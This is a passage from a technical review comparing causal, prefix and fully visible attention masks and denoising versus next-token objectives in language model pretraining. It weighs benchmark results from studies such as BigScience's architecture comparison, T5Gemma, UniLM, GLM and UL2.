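The causal LM with 355 million parameters scores 85.8. Using a prefix mask in pretraining raises the score to 86.2. Denoising lowers it to 85.2 under a causal mask but raises it to 88.0 with full visibility. The prefix mask alone therefore contributes very little, and most of the gain appears only when the model also trains on a denoising objective. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a model has to train with bidirectional context to learn to use bidirectional attention well. That describes the pattern well but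 doesn't really explain it.

The cleanest comparison of masks in the study is between the two denoising models, which have the same objective and the same number of supervised tokens. Full visibility raised the model's better score by 1.2 points at 125 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 355 million. At the larger size, it also raised accuracy at guessing a hidden word from 73.43% to 75.06%. A causal mask can therefore lower accuracy on understanding tasks, as claimed in premise 2, at least in models that learn by denoising.

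For models that learn by predicting text, Artetxe and colleagues found that the prefix LM leads the causal LM by between zero and one point, much less than the six points Raffel and colleagues found on GLUE with models of similar size. Artetxe and colleagues trained on about three times as much text and read the label from a new output layer instead of having the model write it. Their result is closer to the near-tie that Tay and colleagues found on SuperGLUE, which is another reason to distrust the very low causal scores in the T5 study.

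The prefix mask's small gain appears mostly on tasks that require comparing two texts. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the prefix LM led by 1.3 points at 125 million parameters and by 0.8 at 355 million. It also led slightly at both sizes on MNLI and on MRPC, a paraphrase test. It trailed at both sizes on CoLA, where the model judges whether a single sentence is grammatical. This pattern would be expected if the causal mask's weakness is that earlier text can't attend to later text. RTE, a small inference dataset, doesn't fit the pattern, because the prefix LM trailed by about a point.

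At 6.7 billion parameters, the fully visible denoising model beat the causal LM by an average of 2.4 points, but this average depends heavily on two datasets, RTE (6.5 points) and MRPC (5.1). The lead was 1.1 points on both MNLI and QNLI, and less than half a point on the two single-sentence tasks.

The table also shows that switching masks after pretraining can lower accuracy. When Artetxe and colleagues gave the causal LM full visibility only at fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.9% at the smallest size, and the larger models lost between eight and ten points. The fully visible denoising model lost about as much at most sizes when switched to causal attention. The prefix LM, which had trained with both kinds of attention, changed little. A low score after a switch may therefore reflect the model's lack of training with the new mask more than a weakness of the mask itself, though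 *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that full visibility at fine-tuning helped two causally pretrained Gemma models.

Without fine-tuning, the causal LM was more accurate than the BERT-like model even on MNLI, an understanding task, at four of the five model sizes, including the largest (55.27% against 53.97%). Artetxe and colleagues turned each MNLI example into a prompt with "Yes", "No" or "Also" between the premise and the hypothesis. The causal LM scored each of the three completed texts as a whole, while the BERT-like model filled the gap directly.

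### Experiments with equal supervision

Artetxe and colleagues list the unequal number of supervised tokens as a limitation, but they did not test whether it explains the prefix LM's deficit. The obvious test would be to pretrain a causal LM with a loss only on the same random suffixes that the prefix LM learns from. One could also train the prefix LM for twice as long, although it would then process twice as much text. Nobody seems to have published either experiment for general pretraining, but several studies have run similar ones.

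In the translation study by Zhang and Ghorbani's team, the prefix LM stayed slightly ahead of the causal LM when both were trained with a loss on the translation only. With equal supervision, then, the fully visible prefix improved generation. But the models learned only from sentence pairs, and a source sentence is a very informative prefix. A random piece of a web page may help less in predicting the next piece.

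*PaliGemma* supports the same conclusion. The model normally has a loss only on its output, so a causal mask on the input need not change the number of supervised tokens. A causal mask on the prompt text gave clearly worse results than the prefix mask, whether or not it also covered the image. The proposed explanation is that the prefix mask lets image tokens attend to the question.

*CodeGen2* (2023) tested whether a prefix LM learns more slowly because of its missing supervision. It compared a prefix LM with a causal LM on HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs from descriptions. The prefix LM lagged for the first 100,000 training steps, then matched the causal LM for most of the remaining training. The visible prefix caused no lasting harm on this generation task, but it didn't help either. HumanEval only counts solved problems, so it could easily miss a difference of one or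 two percent in perplexity.

In the largest-scale comparison, the models still had unequal numbers of supervised tokens. The causal LMs that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2025 had 1.6 trillion, while their encoder-decoders had 0.8 trillion because they used half of each text as input and predicted the other half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the causal LMs' more efficient use of training tokens may explain why they made better use of large computing budgets. However, perplexity did not account for all the differences between the models. The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder had about the same perplexity as the 4-billion-parameter causal LM but did much worse on prompted tasks before instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts did not suit the encoder-decoder.

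Another approach, used in the fully visible network of Ewer and colleagues, is to keep a loss on every token but let earlier tokens attend to later ones. The network works like a prefix LM whose prefix grows by one token at a time. The next token isn't in the input yet, so the network can't copy it. It had slightly lower perplexity than the causal network and made fewer errors on a small test of pronouns (39% against 44%) and, after fine-tuning, on working out family relationships from a text (0.5% against 0.9%).

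Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, achieve part of this effect with less computation. Their example is the sentence "the old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. In a causal LM, the key at "man" is fixed before the model processes "the boat". Song and colleagues keep half of the keys fixed and update the other half with every new token, so that "man" can match different queries after the model processes "the boat". The updates use only text already processed. An equivalent formula lets them train on all positions at once, without the repeated passes that Ewer and colleagues need.

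They trained models on 50 billion tokens with and without the new keys, with nearly the same number of parameters:

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary causal attention | Perplexity, updated keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 16.41 | 16.32 |
| 0.35 billion | 14.00 | 13.67 |
| 0.75 billion | 12.27 | 11.84 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.31 | 10.92 |

At the largest size, average accuracy on eight benchmarks also rose from 50.0% to 51.8% with five examples in the prompt, but only from 50.3% to 50.7% with none. These results count against the idea that reading earlier text in both directions harms prediction. They are weaker evidence about the mask itself, because the new keys also change how the network calculates its attention weights. Song and colleagues think part of the mechanism works as a gate that reduces the influence of old, irrelevant tokens, which could help for reasons unrelated to later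 context.

### Differences between objectives with equal counts

A network can learn at different speeds under two objectives that supervise the same number of tokens. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the same web text, both with a causal mask. One predicted tokens from left to right. The other received them in a random order, along with the position of the token to predict next, so it might have to guess "Maria" from "house" and "sold". Both had a loss on every token, but the random-order network learned much more slowly at first. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because a single set of weights has to fit too many orders, many of them uninformative.

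The same problem increases the compute needed to train diffusion language models. They learn to restore texts in which anything from a few tokens to all of them may be missing, so on average about half of the tokens contribute to the loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure the extra compute. A diffusion model of this kind trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations predicted text only as well as a causal LM trained with 12.8 times fewer. Doubling the diffusion model's training would equalize the number of supervised tokens, so the shortage of them accounts for only a small part of this ratio.

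Wang and He's team also trained models that process text in blocks from left to right and fill in missing tokens only within the current block. The ratio fell to 9.6 with blocks of 32 tokens and to 4.1 with blocks of four. The closer the task was to ordinary next-token prediction, the less computation the model needed. A prefix LM already predicts its output from left to right, so it avoids most of this extra computation.

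For understanding tasks, having more supervised tokens seems to matter mainly early in training. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some by next-token prediction under a causal mask and others by masked language modeling with bidirectional attention. After fine-tuning, the next-token models did better on classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 pretraining steps. The masked models then overtook them, even though their loss covered only 40% of the text, or 40 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. On labeling individual words, such as names, the next-token models matched or beat the masked models through the end of pretraining.

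Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also varied the share of hidden tokens from 20% to 50%, which gives 2.5 times as many supervised tokens. No share was best for every task and model size, perhaps because hiding more tokens also leaves less text to predict them from. The team fine-tuned all its models with full visibility, which the next-token models had not used in pretraining. Some of those models' deficit may therefore come from the change of mask rather than from next-token prediction.

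## Why the ranking changes after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested the same models straight after pretraining and again after multitask fine-tuning. These models had about 40 times as many parameters as the single-stack models in the T5 study. The causal LM performed best after pretraining. An encoder-decoder trained by denoising performed best after fine-tuning, although that kind of model had scored close to chance before.

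### Six models, tested before and after

Wang and colleagues worked within BigScience, an open research project that needed a design for its 176-billion-parameter model, later named BLOOM. They compared a causal LM, a prefix LM and an encoder-decoder, each with two pretraining objectives, and trained one model for each combination on 168 billion tokens of C4. One objective was denoising. The other was next-token prediction for the causal LM and the prefix objective for the other two architectures. The causal and prefix LMs had 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, while the encoder-decoders had 48 layers and 11 billion parameters, which made the computation roughly equal. All six models processed the same amount of text, but the number of tokens they were trained to predict differed.

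The team then fine-tuned each model on another 13 billion tokens of prompted tasks. These came from the training collection for T0, an encoder-decoder that an earlier project had fine-tuned in this way. There were two zero-shot test suites:

- **EAI-Eval** has 31 datasets with one prompt each, in wording that mostly goes back to the GPT-3 paper.
- **T0-Eval** has 11 datasets with several prompts each, and a model's score on a dataset is its median accuracy over the prompts.

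Ten of the 11 T0-Eval datasets are also in EAI-Eval, with different prompts. Three other EAI-Eval datasets were part of the fine-tuning collection, so the scores on those three after fine-tuning are not really zero-shot.

| Model and objective | EAI-Eval, before | EAI-Eval, after | T0-Eval, before | T0-Eval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal LM, next-token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix LM, prefix objective | 43.5 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 |
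| Encoder-decoder, prefix objective | 39.9 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Causal LM, denoising | – | 47.1 | – | 50.3 |
| Prefix LM, denoising | – | 51.0 | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, denoising | – | 51.3 | – | 60.6 |
| Chance | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Before fine-tuning, T0-Eval can't separate the models because they all score within a point of chance. On EAI-Eval, the causal LM led the prefix LM by 0.7 points, up from 0.2 halfway through pretraining. The prefix LM had only half as many supervised tokens, so the mask may not have caused this gap. The encoder-decoder scored 3.6 points below the prefix LM, although it had the same objective and could also read its input in both directions. Its lower score must therefore have another cause, perhaps the separation into two stacks.

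Wang and colleagues left the denoising models out of this first test because those models had done so badly halfway through pretraining. At that point, the encoder-decoder scored 34.6 on EAI-Eval, less than two points above chance, and the other two denoising models scored just under 38.

Fine-tuning turned the encoder-decoder trained by denoising from the weakest model into the strongest. Its lead on T0-Eval was large. Even with only half of the pretraining, it scored 56.5 after fine-tuning, more than any other design reached with full pretraining. On EAI-Eval, the top three models, including the ordinary causal LM, were within a point of one another. The encoder-decoder also had more than twice as many parameters as the others, which may explain part of its lead.

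Among the models trained to predict text, fine-tuning changed the ranking of the two masks only on T0-Eval, where the prefix LM overtook the causal LM and led by 2.6 points. On EAI-Eval, the causal LM's lead grew from 0.7 to 1.5 points. The denoising models allow a fairer comparison because both masks are used with the same objective and the same number of supervised tokens. Among these models, the prefix mask scored 3.9 points higher on EAI-Eval and 4.9 points higher on T0-Eval. It was also ahead when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the models, and Artetxe and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction with smaller models.

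The effect of the objective depended on the architecture. Replacing text prediction with denoising raised the encoder-decoder's scores by 7.1 and 14.8 points and the prefix LM's by 2.1 and 1.2, but lowered the causal LM's by 3.3 and 1.1. This is a problem for premise 4, which treats the mask and the objective as causes that can be weighed separately.

### What fine-tuning teaches

To do well on a prompted test, a model has to find the answer and produce it as the continuation of the prompt. A causal LM is trained to continue text throughout pretraining, while a denoising model is trained only to fill in placeholders, which an ordinary prompt doesn't contain. The denoising model might therefore fail the test even if it has learned what it needs to judge the text.

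One of Wang and colleagues' preliminary experiments supports this explanation. They trained an encoder-decoder by denoising on 38 billion tokens, then by the prefix objective on only 4 billion, which gave it practice at continuing text. It scored 38.6 on EAI-Eval, four points more than an encoder-decoder trained by denoising alone on 84 billion. When the models then went through multitask fine-tuning, the extra stage made no consistent difference, presumably because fine-tuning teaches the same skill.

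This explanation doesn't account for all the results. The encoder-decoder trained with the prefix objective had already been trained to continue text during pretraining, yet it was the worst of the six models after fine-tuning. The causal LM trained by denoising could also learn the format during fine-tuning, but it remained well behind the prefix LM with the same objective. Fine-tuning seems to remove one obstacle and reveal other differences between the models.

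### The tasks and prompts behind the averages

EAI-Eval favors causal LMs more than T0-Eval does, partly because of its prompts. The GPT-3 team tuned these prompts by hand to improve a causal LM's performance, and they tend to present a task as text to continue. Volunteers wrote the T0 prompts to be natural and varied, and these more often explain the task. Every model did better with a task's EAI prompt than with the average T0 prompt for that task, but the difference was greatest for causal LMs that had not been fine-tuned.

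Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the prompts from that of the tasks by using the EAI prompts throughout and splitting the suite into the datasets it shares with T0-Eval and the rest. Encoder-decoders did better on the shared datasets, but the causal LM did far better on the rest. Much of its lead there came from LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. This amounts to next-token prediction, and guessing scores zero, so the gaps between models can be very large.

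Each dataset counts for 1/31 of the EAI-Eval average, so a lead of 31 points on LAMBADA raises the average by one point. The causal LM's lead of 1.5 points over the prefix LM after fine-tuning is equivalent to a lead of 46 points on a single dataset. Wang and colleagues think their main findings hold for broad mixtures of tasks, and that seems right for the large gaps on T0-Eval. But I would not rank the causal LM against the best encoder-decoder based on the 0.9 points between them on EAI-Eval.

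None of these tests requires a model to write more than a few words. Wang and colleagues say that a fine-tuned encoder-decoder may not suit open-ended writing, but they did not test this, so their results bear on premises 1, 2 and 4 but not on premise 3.

### Converting one design into the other

A developer might want both designs if one is best before fine-tuning and the other is best after it. Wang and colleagues converted a causal LM into a prefix LM, and the reverse, by switching the mask and continuing pretraining with a different objective.

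Wang and colleagues first took a prefix LM trained by denoising and continued training it with a causal mask and next-token prediction. It needed 105 billion further tokens to reach the loss that a new causal LM reaches after 168 billion, so conversion was 1.6 times faster than starting from scratch. The opposite conversion, from a causal LM to a prefix LM trained by denoising, needed only about 51 billion tokens and was 3.3 times faster. They recommend training a causal LM first and then converting it, which gives a developer both models for 1.3 times the training compute of one. They also tried to turn an encoder-decoder into a causal LM by leaving the encoder's input empty, but this worked less well than training a new model.

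To see whether the conversion improves accuracy, they gave a causal LM 51 billion more tokens in one of two ways and then fine-tuned it:

| Further pretraining | Mask in fine-tuning | EAI-Eval | T0-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, causal mask | Causal | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Next-token, causal mask | Prefix | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Denoising, prefix mask | Prefix | 52.3 | 54.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the mask used during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching the mask at that stage makes no meaningful difference. This is clearly true of T0-Eval. On EAI-Eval, the switch added a full point, as much as the denoising stage did. The converted model therefore tied for first on that suite, although Wang and colleagues state that it beat all the others. On T0-Eval, only the model with the denoising stage improved. A causal LM may need some training that rewards two-way reading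 before a visible prefix helps it much, as Artetxe and colleagues also concluded.

### The same test at five sizes

Wang and colleagues matched their designs by computation, while Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison at five sizes, matched the number of parameters. After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both designs on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, computing the loss only on the output. They also fine-tuned a version of each causal LM with a prefix mask. The table gives average zero-shot scores over a varied set of tasks, including inference, science questions and translation.

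| Parameters | Causal, before | Encoder-decoder, before | Causal, after | Causal switched to prefix mask, after | Encoder-decoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 21.1 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 31.2 |
| 1 billion | 24.4 | 18.8 | 43.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 |
| 2 billion | 26.3 | 19.4 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 19.4 | 54.6 | 58.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.1 | 20.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

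Before fine-tuning, the causal LM's lead grew with size, from 3 points to 11, while the encoder-decoder gained only two points from a fiftyfold increase in parameters. These scores understate how well encoder-decoders scale. Their perplexity improved with size at about the same rate as the causal LMs', and after fine-tuning they led at four of the five sizes. With examples in the prompt, the causal LM led by 8.2 points at 8 billion parameters before fine-tuning, and the encoder-decoder led by 2.3 afterwards.

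This result is closer to a draw than a reversal, since the causal LM won three of the ten comparisons after fine-tuning. But a draw at equal parameter counts is a good result for the encoder-decoder, which needs about half the computation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the causal LM's early lead comes mostly from the similarity between its pretraining and the prompted tests rather than from greater ability.

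A causal LM fine-tuned with a prefix mask was the best model in most rows. It beat the ordinary causal LM in nine of ten comparisons, by 2.3 to 6.4 points in the zero-shot tests, and usually beat the encoder-decoder as well. The two causal LMs in each comparison had the same pretraining and the same supervised tokens in fine-tuning, so the mask is the likely cause. This contradicts the null result on T0-Eval. One possible reason is that fine-tuning lasted 190,000 steps here and 10,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A model may need the longer fine-tuning to learn to use connections that the causal mask blocked during pretraining.

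### Newer recipes

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, trained encoder-decoders with the recipe for Gemma 2, a family of causal LMs from Google. Most of their models started from the weights of a causal LM, but they also trained some from scratch on 8 trillion tokens with the prefix objective. In the from-scratch models, the encoder and decoder were each as large as the causal LM used for comparison, so the comparison matched the compute needed to run the models, not their parameter counts. The scores before and after instruction tuning come from different sets of tasks, so only the gap between the two models in each pair can be compared across the two stages.

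| Parameters per stack | Causal, before | Encoder-decoder, before | Causal, after | Encoder-decoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 23.4 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 57 million | 26.7 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 205 million | 32.3 | 30.9 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| 780 million | 39.7 | 37.7 | 23.5 | 28.8 |
| 2 billion | 47.9 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 43.9 |

At the three larger sizes, the encoder-decoder trails the causal LM by one or two points before fine-tuning and leads by four or five afterward. The 2-billion-parameter causal LM had even been through reinforcement learning after its instruction tuning, while the encoder-decoder had not.

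Zhang and Moiseev's team tested how much of such a lead comes from the mask, using an encoder-decoder that they had built from two copies of the 2-billion-parameter causal LM and trained further. After instruction tuning, it scored 46.4, compared with 41.7 when they kept the encoder causal and 39.0 for the original causal LM. Two-way reading therefore accounts for 4.7 points of the 7.4-point lead over the original, and the doubled parameters and further training could account for the rest. The same change of mask added 4.1 points before instruction tuning, so the benefit predates fine-tuning.

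The same pattern appeared when Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted the newer Gemma 3 models in a similar way in *T5Gemma 2*. With 4 billion parameters per stack, the encoder-decoder was within two points of Gemma 3 in four of five categories after pretraining. After light instruction tuning, it led by two to three points in those four categories and by 12 on long inputs, although Gemma 3 had received much more thorough tuning.

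No from-scratch comparison larger than the 8-billion-parameter one seems to have appeared in 2026. In *Block-Based Double Decoders*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 100 million parameters on up to a billion tokens. At the largest size, the encoder-decoder's loss was about 0.7 higher than the causal LM's, or roughly twice the perplexity. The encoder-decoder was trained on span corruption, then briefly on predicting the second part of a text from the first. The study includes no instruction tuning, so it compares the models only before fine-tuning, when causal LMs usually do better.

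*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) skips the first stage and trains models from scratch on only instructions and responses. One series of experiments used an ordinary Transformer with a billion parameters and matched computation. With a causal mask and a loss on all tokens, the model averaged 41.9% over eight benchmarks. Restricting the loss to the response raised the average to 57.6%, and then using a prefix mask over the instruction raised it to 65.3%. This last step changed only the mask and improved results on all eight benchmarks. The gain was 21 points on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, but only 1.3 on MATH, where the problems are short and the solutions long.

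This is some of the clearest evidence for the prefix mask at equal supervision, though the weakest of the three models scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions, so some results in the series may reflect answer format more than reading ability. The result also does not hold in every domain. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a model that plans how to synthesize a molecule given as a prompt. Its first suggestion was right for 22.5% of the targets with a causal mask and 13.8% with a prefix mask.

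### What "better at understanding" can mean

Among models of the same size, scores before fine-tuning predict scores after it surprisingly badly. Zhang and Moiseev's team calculated rank correlations from the results of all their variants, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across all sizes, the correlation between scores before and after instruction tuning was 0.97, because larger models do better at both stages. Among models of the same size, it averaged 0.42, and the correlation between the early scores and fine-tuned accuracy on SuperGLUE averaged only 0.05. The early score is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two masks or objectives, since that choice is between models of the same size.

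Zhang and Moiseev's team fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE and read the label from a new output layer, so the scores did not depend on prompts. The gap between the models still depended on whether fine-tuning started from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned versions. Starting from the pretrained versions, the 9-billion-parameter causal LM scored 82.5 and the encoder-decoder built from it scored 91.4. Starting from the instruction-tuned versions, they scored 89.8 and 91.4. Instruction tuning had closed most of the nine-point gap without any change to the causal LM's mask. It did not close the gap in the smaller models, which had up to 780 million parameters per stack, so a causal LM may have to be fairly large to catch up in this way.

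The length of pretraining also matters. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) followed a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder-only model through 8.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and compared it with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter causal LM. Both models kept improving with more pretraining when tested with five examples in the prompt. After instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions, the encoder stopped benefiting from further pretraining, while the causal LM kept improving. The two models differ in size, data and objective, so the mask may not be the reason. Still, Wang and colleagues pretrained their models on only 168 billion tokens, and a design that leads at that point could fall behind with more pretraining.

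"Understanding" also covers tasks that make different demands. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model in *T5Gemma 2* beat Gemma 3 on DROP by 66.7 to 60.3 but lost on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 53.1 to 65.7. Zhang and Moiseev's 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Two-way reading can help a model find and combine information in a passage, but it can't supply facts that are missing from the input, and the further training may have removed some of the knowledge these models had stored. The causal mask's disadvantage therefore depends on the task and the stage of training. When models are fine-tuned to answer from a given text, two-way reading of the input usually adds a few points of accuracy. In prompted tests straight after pretraining, the advantage is small or absent, and the training objective matters more.

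## Training one model for both kinds of task

If understanding and generation trade against each other, a model trained for both must do worse at one of them than a specialist with the same size, data and computation. Since 2019, several teams have tried to build a single model that matches specialists at both. One approach changes the mask during training. Another keeps a prefix mask and varies the text the model must predict, so researchers can measure the effect of the objective separately from that of the mask.

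### UniLM: four masks, one objective

Dong and colleagues trained their model, UniLM, with full visibility for a third of the time and with a prefix mask for another third. They split the remaining third equally between a causal mask and its mirror image, under which each token can attend only to itself and later tokens. Under every mask, the model had to restore the 15% of tokens that the team had hidden behind placeholders. The team also added a vector to each token to indicate which mask was in use.

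They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each task, with full visibility for understanding and a prefix mask for generation. On understanding tasks, UniLM matched or slightly beat the larger version of BERT, a network of the same size. UniLM scored 87.0 on MNLI, against BERT's 86.7, and 80.5 on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer, against BERT's 78.9. On CNN/Daily Mail, it set a record with a ROUGE-L of 40.51, about two points above the best earlier system that wrote its own sentences. On CoQA, it scored 84.9 when it marked the answer in the passage and 82.5 when it wrote the answer out. The best earlier system that wrote out its answers scored 45.4.

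Generation also helped understanding. Dong and colleagues used UniLM to generate nine million questions about passages and added them to the training data for the SQuAD 2.0 model. The model's score rose from 80.5 to 84.7, though they attribute about half of this gain to a denoising task added at the same time.

These results show that one pretrained network can be a good starting point for both kinds of task, but they give little evidence of what the masks contributed. UniLM started from BERT's finished weights and trained for another 770,000 steps, so its small lead over BERT may come from the additional training. The older summarization systems had much less pretraining than UniLM. Dong and colleagues suggest using the left-to-right mode to write long texts, but they did not test it on that task. Because the objective was the same under all four masks, training the same network under one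 mask at a time would have been a good test of the masks, but they left such experiments to future work.

Bao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *UNILMv2*, ran some comparisons of this kind, but between objectives. Their network predicts the hidden tokens twice in a single pass. It first guesses each one independently, as BERT does, and then restores them in a random order, so that later guesses can use the tokens already restored. They also trained networks on only one of the two tasks, with the same data and number of steps:

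| Training task | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guesses | 81.3 | 84.9 | 92.4 |
| Guesses in sequence | 79.9 | 84.9 | 92.5 |
| Both | 81.8 | 85.6 | 93.0 |

Training on both tasks added 0.5 to 0.7 points to the better single-task score. The unhidden words could attend to one another in all three networks, so the gain comes from the objectives. But the joint network also makes twice as many predictions per text, so the gain might not come from the variety of objectives. All three tests measure understanding, so the comparison can't show whether joint training weakens generation.

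### GLM: gaps of different lengths

*GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) kept a prefix mask throughout and varied the gaps in the text. For example, if the text is "Maria sold the house in May" and the gaps are "sold" and "in May", the network receives "Maria (gap) the house (gap)", in which all tokens can attend to one another. It then writes the missing pieces one token at a time, taking the gaps in random order. If "in May" comes first, the network can use it when it writes "sold". Each written token has two position numbers, one for its gap and one for its place inside the gap, so the input doesn't show how long a missing piece is. The task resembles BERT's when the gaps are short and is closer to ordinary generation when one gap covers at least half of the text.

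Du and colleagues first trained GLM on short gaps only, using the same data as BERT and networks of the same size. The larger GLM averaged 77.0 on SuperGLUE and BERT averaged 72.0. But they had fine-tuned GLM to fill a gap in a sentence such as "It's really (gap)", where "good" stands for a positive label, while BERT used an extra output layer. When they tried each model with the other method, the result changed:

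| Model | Extra output layer | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| GLM | 70.0 | 77.0 |

GLM does slightly worse than BERT with the output layer. With gap filling, it clearly beats BERT on ReCoRD and WSC, two SuperGLUE tasks. Their answers are often several tokens long, and BERT can't fill in such answers properly. Both models read the whole input in both directions, so the mask over the input can't explain any of these differences.

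Du and colleagues trained a second version to also cover generation, using one long gap in half of the training. This lowered the SuperGLUE average from 77.0 to 75.7. At equal size, this GLM had higher perplexity than a GPT-style causal LM trained on the same data. A GLM with 410 million parameters instead of 340 million came close to the causal LM in text prediction, and outperformed it when allowed to read the preceding text in both directions. Its SuperGLUE average also rose to 78.0. The version trained only on short gaps used the same mask but had a perplexity above 100.

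This is close to the comparison with specialists needed to answer the question. Combining the two skills in one model lowers performance, but about a fifth more parameters makes up for the drop. The drop seems to come from dividing the training between two objectives, since the visible context itself lowered perplexity. The comparison is incomplete because Du and colleagues did not test their causal LM on SuperGLUE.

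Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, used the method to train a model with 130 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of English and Chinese. They put short gaps in 30% of the training sequences and a long gap at the end of the other 70%, so roughly 40% of the tokens counted toward the loss. A small part of the training consisted of prompted tasks. The model predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 80.2% of the time, more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, a causal LM with four times as many parameters. With a causal mask, the same weights did about as well as GPT-3. The visible prefix clearly helped this model, but a model trained with one was bound to do somewhat worse without it.

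It is less clear whether the later GLM models kept the prefix mask. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the architecture choices for GLM-4, but the list doesn't include the attention mask. The paper does mention GLM's two-part position numbers, which suggests some continuity with the gap-filling design.

### UL2: a mixture of seven tasks

Tay and colleagues built their UL2 mixture from three kinds of denoising. The regular kind is ordinary span corruption. The sequential kind removes the end of the text, on average the last quarter, and is a form of the prefix objective. The extreme kind removes half of the text, or removes pieces averaging 64 tokens, or both. The sentence that Raffel and colleagues used as an example could appear in any of these forms:

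| Kind | The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Thank you (gap) me to your party last week. | for inviting |
| Sequential | Thank you for inviting me to your party (gap) | last week. |
| Extreme | Thank you (gap) party last week. | for inviting me to your |

The sequential task trains the model to continue a text. In the regular task, the model fills a short gap using the words on both sides, and in the extreme task it writes a longer passage that has to fit what follows. The full mixture has seven settings in equal shares: two regular, one sequential and four extreme. Each text starts with a mode token that identifies the kind of task, and a user can put the same token in front of a prompt.

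In the single-stack models with 167 million parameters, Tay and colleagues used a prefix mask for every objective except the plain causal one, so those objectives can be compared under the same mask. The last column gives the log-likelihood on web text (closer to zero is better).

| Objective, all with a prefix mask | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot | Text prediction |
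|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span corruption | 67.67 | 38.53 | 1.16 | −3.62 |
| Half span corruption, half next-token | 63.36 | 40.78 | 3.03 | −2.38 |
| UL2 mixture | 65.50 | 42.30 | 8.01 | −2.34 |

After fine-tuning, the mixture scored about three points higher on SuperGLUE than the causal LM and the prefix LM, which were nearly tied. That gain therefore came from the mixture's objectives, and span corruption alone gave a larger one. In the one-shot SuperGLUE test, the mixture also beat the causal LM by about three points, but so did the prefix LM, with a simpler objective. The varied objectives therefore added nothing in this test, and the gain came from the prefix mask, the prefix objective or both.

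The mixture's text-prediction score is the most surprising. The mixture removes only about 31% of a text on average, so it has fewer supervised tokens than the prefix objective and less than a third as many as the causal LM. Yet it predicted web text as well as the causal LM (−2.35) and clearly better than the prefix LM (−2.54). If all the models predicted the same tokens from the same context, a shortage of supervised tokens can't fully explain the prefix LM's lower score, and a visible prefix doesn't necessarily harm text prediction.

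Tay and colleagues also average the percentage gains over nine tests. In a single stack, the average gain over the causal LM is 45.7% for the mixture and 21.4% for the prefix LM. Their headline figure of 76.1% is for an encoder-decoder compared with a causal LM that has half as many parameters. These averages depend heavily on one-shot scores near zero. On ToTTo, for example, the mixture raises the score from 0.2 to 5.8, which counts as a gain of 2,800% even though both scores are poor. After fine-tuning, the gains on individual tests ranged from 0.6% to 5.2%.

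There is also reason to doubt their causal baseline. Tay and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and about 15 times as many training tokens. The causal LM, now with half a billion parameters, scored 62.3 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, almost the same as the small model's score. A model should gain something from that much extra training, so a problem with the fine-tuning seems likely. The comparison between the mixture and span corruption is more trustworthy. In encoder-decoders of the original size, the mixture beat span corruption on all nine tests, including fine-tuned SuperGLUE (73.1 to 72.0) and one-shot XSum (11.5 to 7.5). At the larger size, it won seven of eight tests, losing only on fine-tuned SuperGLUE (83.3 to 84.7).

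In a further set of encoder-decoders, Tay and colleagues varied the share of the sequential task. Visibility was the same in all of these models:

| Sequential share | Average lengths of the other gaps | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | XSum, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 8 and 12 tokens | 73.7 | 2.6 |
| 14% | 3, 8 and 12 tokens | 71.9 | 4.1 |
| All | – | 69.3 | 6.5 |
| 11% | 3, 8, 32 and 64 tokens | 73.1 | 10.4 |

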